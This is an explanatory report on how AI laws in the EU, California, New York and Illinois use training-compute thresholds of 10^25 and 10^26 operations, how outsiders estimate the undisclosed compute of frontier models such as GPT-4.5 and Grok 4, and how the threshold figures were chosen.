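# Compute Thresholds in AI Law When Frontier Training Figures Are Not Public

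## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Since 2023, several governments have used such thresholds to decide which models their laws cover. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations. A US executive order that is no longer in force used 10^26, and California, New York and Illinois have since written that figure into state law. Most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds a threshold.

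### Operations and speed

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. The figure 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large.

The abbreviation FLOPs is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. Policy writing confuses the two fairly often. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains the FLOPs in the state laws as operations per second.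 Under that reading, the thresholds would measure the speed of the hardware instead of the total computation used to train a model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) shows how to calculate the total operations in a training run from the speed of its chips. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that rate, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, and multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a week-long run. Ten thousand A100s would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their rated maximum.

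California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law, contained both kinds of threshold. The bill's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also defines a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

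The EU counts floating-point operations, while the American texts count "integer or floating-point operations". Heim and Koessler prefer the broader term because AI training could move to another kind of arithmetic. The laws also differ on which stages of training count toward the total.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, recommend using training compute only to pick out, early and cheaply, the few general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that more training compute goes with lower loss, a measure of prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model gives more help to someone who wants to misuse it. People also rely on it more widely, so its failures do more damage.

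There are also practical reasons to use compute. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins from the model's design and the amount of data, or later from records of hardware use. Developers have their own reasons to calculate it in advance, since a large run costs millions of dollars and needs careful planning. A capability test has to wait until there is a model to test. Compute is also hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much weaker, but cutting compute while keeping the same architecture and training method makes the model less capable.

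A high compute threshold exempts most small developers, because few universities or start-ups spend enough on computing to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost at about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. They assume an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and they leave out salaries and all computing other than the final large run. The exemption protects small developers less over time, because the amount of computing a dollar buys from machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years.

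Heim and Koessler's remaining reason is that training compute is externally verifiable. A cloud company could measure how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the design of its model. A regulator with the power to question the cloud company could also use that measurement, but a newspaper or university researcher could not unless somebody published it. A developer that trains in its own data centres has no outside provider to confirm the count.

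The main objection is that compute is only a proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler concede most of it. Compute correlates only loosely with loss, as does loss with capability and capability with risk. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though further scaling reversed the pattern in some cases. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with an attack.

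Progress in training methods weakens the connection further. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms for language models help as much as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, after three years a run of 10^25 operations would achieve what once took sixteen times as many. Governor Gavin Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In a passage that CSIS reproduces, he wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill targeted.

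Heim and Koessler answer that a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model, and that the test results should then decide which safety measures a developer must take. Regulation in other areas works this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, without presuming that each of them does harm. This approach works well for a harmless model above the threshold, since its developer loses only some time and money, but less well for a dangerous model below it, because the testing duty does not apply. Other laws may cover some of these dangerous models, and the EU has a separate route for them.

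### Seven legal texts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect. Companies had to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Commerce Department issued that month, would have required exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights (learned numerical parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

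The EU AI Act's threshold is less binding. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. CSIS describes a lower tier that starts at 10^23 operations and carries only technical documentation and copyright duties.

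California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs $70 million. At that price, the cost test would have been the stricter one from the start, since a model would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations to meet it, and more if computing became cheaper.

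After the veto, the legislature passed SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of that year's statutes, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the text. The statute uses the company's revenue where the vetoed bill used the model's cost. Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual gross revenue above $500 million together with their affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

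New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) adopts California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

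Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315*, the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits begin in 2028 in the version the state Senate passed. By October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treated all three state laws as enacted.

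| Legal text | Compute figure | Added revenue or cost test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Notify the government of training; report on security of model weights; share results of adversarial safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | In force since August 2024 |
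| California SB 1047 | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training cost above $100 million; fine-tuning cost above $10 million | Safety protocol; ability to shut the model down; yearly audit; incident reports | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: risk framework, summaries of risk assessments | Enacted September 2025 |
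| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California, with incident reports in 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit for large developers | Enacted July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
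| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | None | Licence to export the weights of closed models | Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 |

The three state laws use thresholds based on training compute, but they do not require anyone to publish that figure. California's transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a means of contact. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The report does not have to include training compute. New York's disclosure statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The statute does not list compute here either, although the state office in charge may require more information.

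New York will, however, publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed. A name on that list will imply that the company has trained, or has begun to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations. The list will not identify the model or show how far above the threshold it is. A transparency report does not reliably show that a particular model is above the threshold, because California and New York both let developers include the report in a longer document, such as the system card that commonly accompanies a release and covers safety, and developers can publish such documents for models below the threshold too.

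### Setting, applying and revising a threshold

Using a compute threshold involves setting it, applying it to particular models, and revising it as the technology changes. Each task has different requirements for the relevant figures, which may be available to the developer, the regulator or the public.

| Task | Developer's knowledge | Regulator's knowledge | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
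| Setting the figure | Helpful, but each company knows only its own runs | Needed: compute and capabilities across the industry | Needed if the lawmaker cannot obtain figures in confidence |
| Applying it | Needed: the company's own compute and revenue | Needed to catch a developer that miscounts or stays silent | Not needed |
| Revising it | Helpful, but each company knows only its own runs | Needed: how compute and capabilities have changed across the industry | Needed if the reviser cannot obtain figures in confidence, or if outsiders are to check its reasoning |

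Applying the law is the easiest case because a company doesn't need public figures to do it. A company planning a training run in California knows the size of the model, the amount of data and the hardware it has reserved, so it can calculate the total compute and compare it with 10^26 operations. It can find last year's revenue in its accounts. SB 53 also covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the threshold, and only the company's own plans can show that intention.

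To enforce a compute threshold, a regulator has to know that a model has crossed it. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission, so the Commission should learn of a model above the threshold whether or not the public does. California has no equivalent filing, so its Attorney General would have to learn of an undeclared frontier model in some other way, for instance from an employee who uses the state's whistleblower protections. A published estimate of training compute might prompt an official to ask questions, but whether the model legally exceeds the threshold would still depend on the developer's own records.

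Public compute figures can also mislead readers about whom a law covers. CSIS found three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 among those tracked by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates training compute: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. It concluded that SB 53 would in practice reach only those models and the two companies behind them. That inference holds only if Epoch's list is complete. A model can be missing from the list and still be subject to the law if its developer has published nothing and outsiders lack the evidence to estimate its compute.

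Heim and Koessler break the lawmaker's problem into linked questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what to measure, at what value the risk begins, and what to require above it. To choose the value, a lawmaker needs to know roughly how much compute existing models used and what those models can do, so one company's records would not be enough. Without this information, the threshold may cover dozens of harmless models or no models at all. In July 2024, shortly before the AI Act entered into force, Heim and Koessler could name only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported more than 10^25 operations. They had to rely on estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the better-known models above that threshold.

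Each time lawmakers revise the threshold, they need the same knowledge again, as well as evidence on whether compute still tracks capability. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it. It must also consider "external verifiability", with the aim of definitions that outside parties can check. But the reports that SB 53 requires contain no compute figures, so outside parties can't use them to check the current definition. The department must hear from industry and academics, so some developers may volunteer their figures. For the others, it will have to use outside estimates.

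## How outsiders estimate training compute that developers do not publish

A few developers still publish enough to calculate a model's training compute with one multiplication. For most leading models, outsiders have only press reports, hardware counts, benchmark scores and remarks by executives, and their estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, or even ten or more. Errors that large can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold if its actual training compute is close to it, though they make no difference for models far above or below.

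Much of the writing on compute thresholds relies on figures from one organisation, Epoch AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) bases its forecast on Epoch's database of notable models, which Kumar and Manning call the most comprehensive public one they know of. CSIS used Epoch's data to count the models above 10^26. When several reports agree on a model's compute, they may be repeating the same estimate.

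### How disclosure shrank

OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Other developers continued to publish such details. Meta disclosed the parameter count and amount of training data for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same for DeepSeek-V3 that December. Both companies let anyone download the weights, which made the models' size hard to hide, but they could have withheld the amount of training data.

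Meta was less open with its next generation of models. It released Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, but it published the report and model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a regular scoring of AI developers, found that training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though part of that fall may come from changes in the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. A company could therefore lose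 points without disclosing less.

### Multiplying parameters by data

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the organisation fills the gaps in its database, prefers to count the arithmetic directly where a developer has published enough. A language model takes in its training text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to predict what comes next. This takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. The total is about six operations per parameter for every token:

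Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer goes through the same data twice, the tokens count twice.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Result | Origin of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published by Meta |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published by DeepSeek |
| GPT-4 | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | Leak in 2023, never confirmed |

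The result for Llama matches the figure in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25. It is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists of many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters, but only the 37 billion used for any one token belong in the formula. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25, about eighteen times too much, and would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. The result with 37 billion is similar to the figure of about 3 × 10^24 that *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, gives for DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model with the same number of active parameters.

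The estimate for GPT-4 uses equally simple arithmetic, but its inputs come from a leak. Epoch AI calculated a very similar figure, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, from training hardware and duration. Epoch's hardware figures also come from secondhand reports, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if Epoch had used published data.

The formula itself introduces little error compared with the error that arises when a developer withholds the inputs. Epoch also counted operations layer by layer for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, and got 7.0 × 10^18. The short formula, applied to the paper's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is about 40% higher. Most of the gap comes from the table that turns words into numbers, which holds many parameters but needs almost no arithmetic.

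A more serious problem is that the formula covers only the training data a developer reports, usually the data for pre-training, the first large run. Heim and Koessler could safely ignore later training in 2024 because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to pre-training compute, and the largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Since then, reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempted answers and the developer rewards the good ones, has become a larger part of training. Developers seldom say how many tokens those attempts contain, so an outsider can have exact figures for pre-training and still underestimate the total.

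### Multiplying chips by time

Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time and each chip's peak speed, as in the earlier A100 example. This gives too high a figure because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Outsiders therefore multiply it by the run's utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed it achieves. Epoch AI puts utilisation at about 30% to 50% for large runs.

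Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. OpenAI said that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to running 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 operations. Epoch had to guess the number format as well as the utilisation, and chose 16-bit because a major company was training the model in 2020. The format affects the estimate because chips run faster with shorter numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers did not report these settings, Epoch says the estimate could change by a factor of four.

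Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the hardware method because Meta also published the chip time, 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed those hours would have produced 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, which implies a utilisation of 35%, within the usual range of 30% to 50%. An outsider who knew only the chip hours would have used that range to estimate between 3.3 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations, which is accurate enough to place the model above the EU threshold and below the American one.

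Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a harder case because the chip hours are also an estimate. Epoch AI started from what it knew about the hardware behind Grok 3 and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. One clue was xAI's statement, reported in Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, that it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch estimated 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million. It warns that xAI's statements are "often vague" and that the uncertainty is significant.

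Epoch AI puts Grok 4's total compute at about 5 × 10^26 operations. At 30% to 50% utilisation, 246 million H100-hours yield less than that, between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take 57% utilisation, or some training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. All of these compute figures are above 10^26, so the discrepancy does not affect the model's position under the state laws.

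Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of a company's data centres. Epoch AI does this using satellite images and permits, and it estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the site would need about four days to perform 10^26 operations. Capacity limits the size of a training run, but for the biggest companies that limit is now so far above the legal thresholds that it can't show whether a particular model exceeds them. Companies also use their chips for other work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes, based on media reports, that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest was split between final training runs and serving customers.

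### Working back from benchmark scores or spending

Developers that publish neither a model's size nor its training hardware usually still publish its test scores, which Epoch AI uses to estimate training compute. For each available benchmark, Epoch AI plots the scores of models whose training compute it knows against that compute. It fits an S-shaped curve, since scores start low, climb and then level off near full marks, and reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question. It then takes the median of the estimates from all the benchmarks.

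Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, excluding each model from the data behind the curves when estimating its compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch lists seven of these comparisons, and in two of them the estimate was above 10^25 operations when the actual figure was below it. The estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24.

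Both errors were overestimates, and there is reason to expect more, because training methods improve and a curve drawn from older models therefore gives too high a figure for a newer one. Epoch tried to limit this by using only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, but it thought the models it was estimating, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were probably more efficient than that. It did not attempt a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later.

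Epoch does not use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models do extra computation while they answer, which raises their scores without any change in training compute. Epoch gave no estimates for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but listed them as probably above 10^25 FLOP because it thought they built on large earlier models and because their developers had enough hardware. The benchmark method therefore works best on ordinary chat models from about 2024 and is of little use for the reasoning models that followed.

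Training compute can also be estimated from spending. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $40 million and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the money would buy 20 million chip hours, which at 40% utilisation would yield about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate from the model's benchmark scores is fairly close, at 3.6 × 10^25. But "a few $10M's" could mean $20 million or $80 million. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about which Anthropic made a similar remark, Epoch's range is 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, which extends from just above the EU threshold to the American one.

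### What the error ranges mean near a threshold

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence levels. It is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one, and a factor of 31 of a "Speculative" one. Epoch rates an entry Confident if the developer reported the figure directly or if Epoch only had to assume the hardware utilisation. It rates an entry Speculative if the estimate depends almost entirely on plausible guesses about hardware and training time.

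An analyst can convert these ranges into a probability that a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose the median estimate is 7 × 10^25, with a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way. Suppose the error is also log-normal, so that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. On a base-10 log scale, a factor of 3 is 0.477. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so one standard deviation here is 0.29. The distance from 7 × 10^25 to 10^26 is 0.155, or about half a standard deviation, so the chance that the model exceeds 10^26 is about 30%.

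| Epoch's confidence level | 90% range | Chance that a model estimated at 7 × 10^25 exceeds 10^26 | Estimates too close to 10^26 to place with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 30% | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 40% | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 43% | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

As the range widens, the chance approaches 50%. The last column shows that even at Epoch's best confidence level, an outsider needs an estimate of at least three times the threshold to be 95% sure that a model is above 10^26. At the Speculative level, every published estimate for a large model, including the one for Grok 4, falls in the uncertain band.

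Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label means the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations is uncertain by a factor of 31, which would leave about a one in three chance that GPT-4 used fewer than 10^25 operations and a more than one in five chance that it used over 10^26. This probably overstates the uncertainty about compute, because the label also covers a model's parameters and dataset size and reflects whichever of the three is least certain.

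Some models are so close to a threshold that the estimator's judgement determines whether they are counted as reaching it. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. On Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. But Inflection had reported 10^25 for the earlier Inflection-2, and the newer model did better on several benchmarks. Epoch therefore assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 and entered 1.0 × 10^25. This assumption is reasonable, but it put the model on the list of those that reach the threshold.

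Epoch lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations and names 22 more that it believes are below that threshold but can't confidently rule out. There was no less uncertainty at a lower threshold. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 operations and another 86 that might have been above it but lacked confirmed training details.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the models of 2026

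Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, vary widely. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations, with low precision. Other evidence suggests a larger run. *GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company had to spread training over several computing clusters while "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times the compute of GPT-4, the total would be about 2 × 10^26. *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts GPT-4.5 at 100 to 200 times the compute of DeepSeek-R1-0528, or roughly 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26.

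The highest of these figures is about nine times the lowest, and 10^26 lies between them. By May 2026, CSIS was counting GPT-4.5 among the three models that Epoch's data placed above 10^26, so Epoch had apparently raised its estimate. Claude Opus 4 was not among the three, although the mid-2025 list gave it 1.5 × 10^26, marked Speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Either Epoch had lowered or withdrawn that figure, or CSIS had counted only the firmer estimates. For both models, a reader of public data would have changed their mind about whether the model was above the threshold, although its training compute had not changed.

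GPT-5 broke a pattern that outsiders had relied on, in which each whole-numbered GPT generation used around 100 times the compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Researchers had found reinforcement-learning techniques that let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get a similar result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training the same. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and, in Epoch's view, had neither the time nor the spare computing power to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

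Epoch's argument that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 concerns only the final training run. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5, since it estimates that the company's spending on research compute rises from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An outsider who inferred the size of the training run from the company's budget, or assumed that the better model must have used more compute, would have got the direction of change wrong.

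Epoch gives no number for GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations, GPT-5 used fewer than 10^26. If GPT-4.5 used several times 10^26, GPT-5 could be above or below 10^26. Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship model after GPT-5 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, as the savings from the new techniques ran out and new data centres opened.

Public estimates are scarcer for closed models released in 2026. In September of that year, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after the model's release. CSIS's list from May contains no 2026 models. Both sources can miss undisclosed runs, so this is only weak evidence that training runs had stopped growing.

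In late 2026, developers began to publish a related measure, pre-training loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. In December, Kaplan (2026) responded with the same kind of loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

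These curves alone don't show how much compute a training run used. Loss falls as training compute rises, but it also falls when a developer finds better training methods or uses better data. OpenAI attributes the recent acceleration mainly to research and compute investments together, without separating them. It also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't run other models on that code to see what loss a known amount of compute would produce. A steep fall in the curve could therefore come from a run far above 10^26 operations or from a more efficient run below it. Anthropic offered more direct evidence in December 2026, when one of its co-founders said that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations.

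## How the figures 10^25 and 10^26 were chosen

When officials in Washington and Brussels settled on their compute thresholds in late 2023, OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. Outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The American threshold of 10^26 is about five times that estimate, and the European threshold of 10^25 is about half of it. The provisions contain no explanation of the figures, so a reader has to infer their origins from proposals of the time, accounts of the EU negotiations and later state bills.

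### Calibration and its errors

Calibrating a threshold means setting it to capture the models the lawmaker wants to cover and few others. A threshold that is too high is underinclusive because it misses some of these models, while one that is too low is overinclusive because it burdens developers of other models. Heim and Koessler point out that overinclusion also burdens the regulator, who has to check reports on models that turn out to be harmless.

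A threshold can also sit exactly where the lawmaker wanted it and still fail because compute no longer tracks capability. This differs from a calibration error, which the lawmaker can correct by moving the threshold. The problem is the use of compute as the measure if no number would separate the intended models from the rest.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a July hearing, gives four examples of modern frontier models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Public estimates put R1 at about 3 × 10^24 operations, some thirty times below the bill's threshold. The committee gave the four models as background and did not say that the bill should cover them all. If legislators did mean to cover R1, they would have needed a threshold low enough to also cover older, weaker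 models that used more compute, such as Inflection-2 from 2023.

### The American figure

Executive Order 14110 set 10^26 as an interim figure until the Secretary of Commerce replaced it. The clause gives no reason for the number. Heim and Koessler read it as aimed at future models, since even by July 2024 no developer had officially reported training a model with that much compute. Their case for a threshold above the frontier is that the next generation of models may have dangerous abilities nobody has seen before, so the government should hear about those models early. But such a threshold misses any existing model that is already dangerous, so they think a regulator should choose 10^26 only if it believes that no current model has worrying capabilities, even after fine-tuning and similar improvements.

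The order's separate threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, was calibrated differently. It was low enough that, by an outside estimate, one existing model exceeded it. But it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, which left a gap. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites Epoch AI researchers' observation that a developer could train a model on every known protein sequence and stay below 10^26 operations. If most of the training data was something else, the lower threshold would not apply either.

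*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several general thresholds that people proposed before the order. In April 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that developers report training runs above 10^27 operations. His colleague Jeff Alstott proposed 10^26 in other Senate testimony that year. In July, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues argued for a threshold slightly above GPT-4, because that model was such a large jump in capability. The Future Society, a think tank, suggested in September that governments might prohibit developing models above 10^26. A day after the order, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium on models above 10^24.

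The highest of these figures is a thousand times the lowest, partly because the proposals attached different consequences to them. Even people who agree on the facts would set different thresholds for a reporting duty and a ban. The order cites none of the proposals. Its drafters may have taken 10^26 from Alstott, or they may have independently picked the next round number above GPT-4's training compute.

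### The European figure

The EU arrived at its figure during a dispute over whether the law should single out large models at all. According to a Council of the EU paper on the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states, initially wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, while the Parliament wanted requirements for foundation models, the large models underlying such systems. Spain, which held the Council presidency, then proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. France and Germany were among the states that opposed this tiered approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, published before a technical meeting on 14 November 2023.

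Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's account of the talks, adds Italy to the opponents and attributes their position to pressure from domestic AI companies. The three governments preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct. The Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. Google also objected, calling threshold criteria based on compute, training data or number of users "unsuitable" in its October position paper, *AIA tiered approach* (2023).

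The proposed figure may have fallen more than tenfold during these weeks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, citing a Euractiv report of 20 November, notes that an earlier version of the threshold might have been higher than 10^26. By 6 December, the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) set the presumption at 10^25. If the earlier figure is correct, negotiators moved the threshold from a level that covered no known model to one that covered GPT-4. The lower figure made the law stricter, although three of the largest member states had been pushing for lighter rules.

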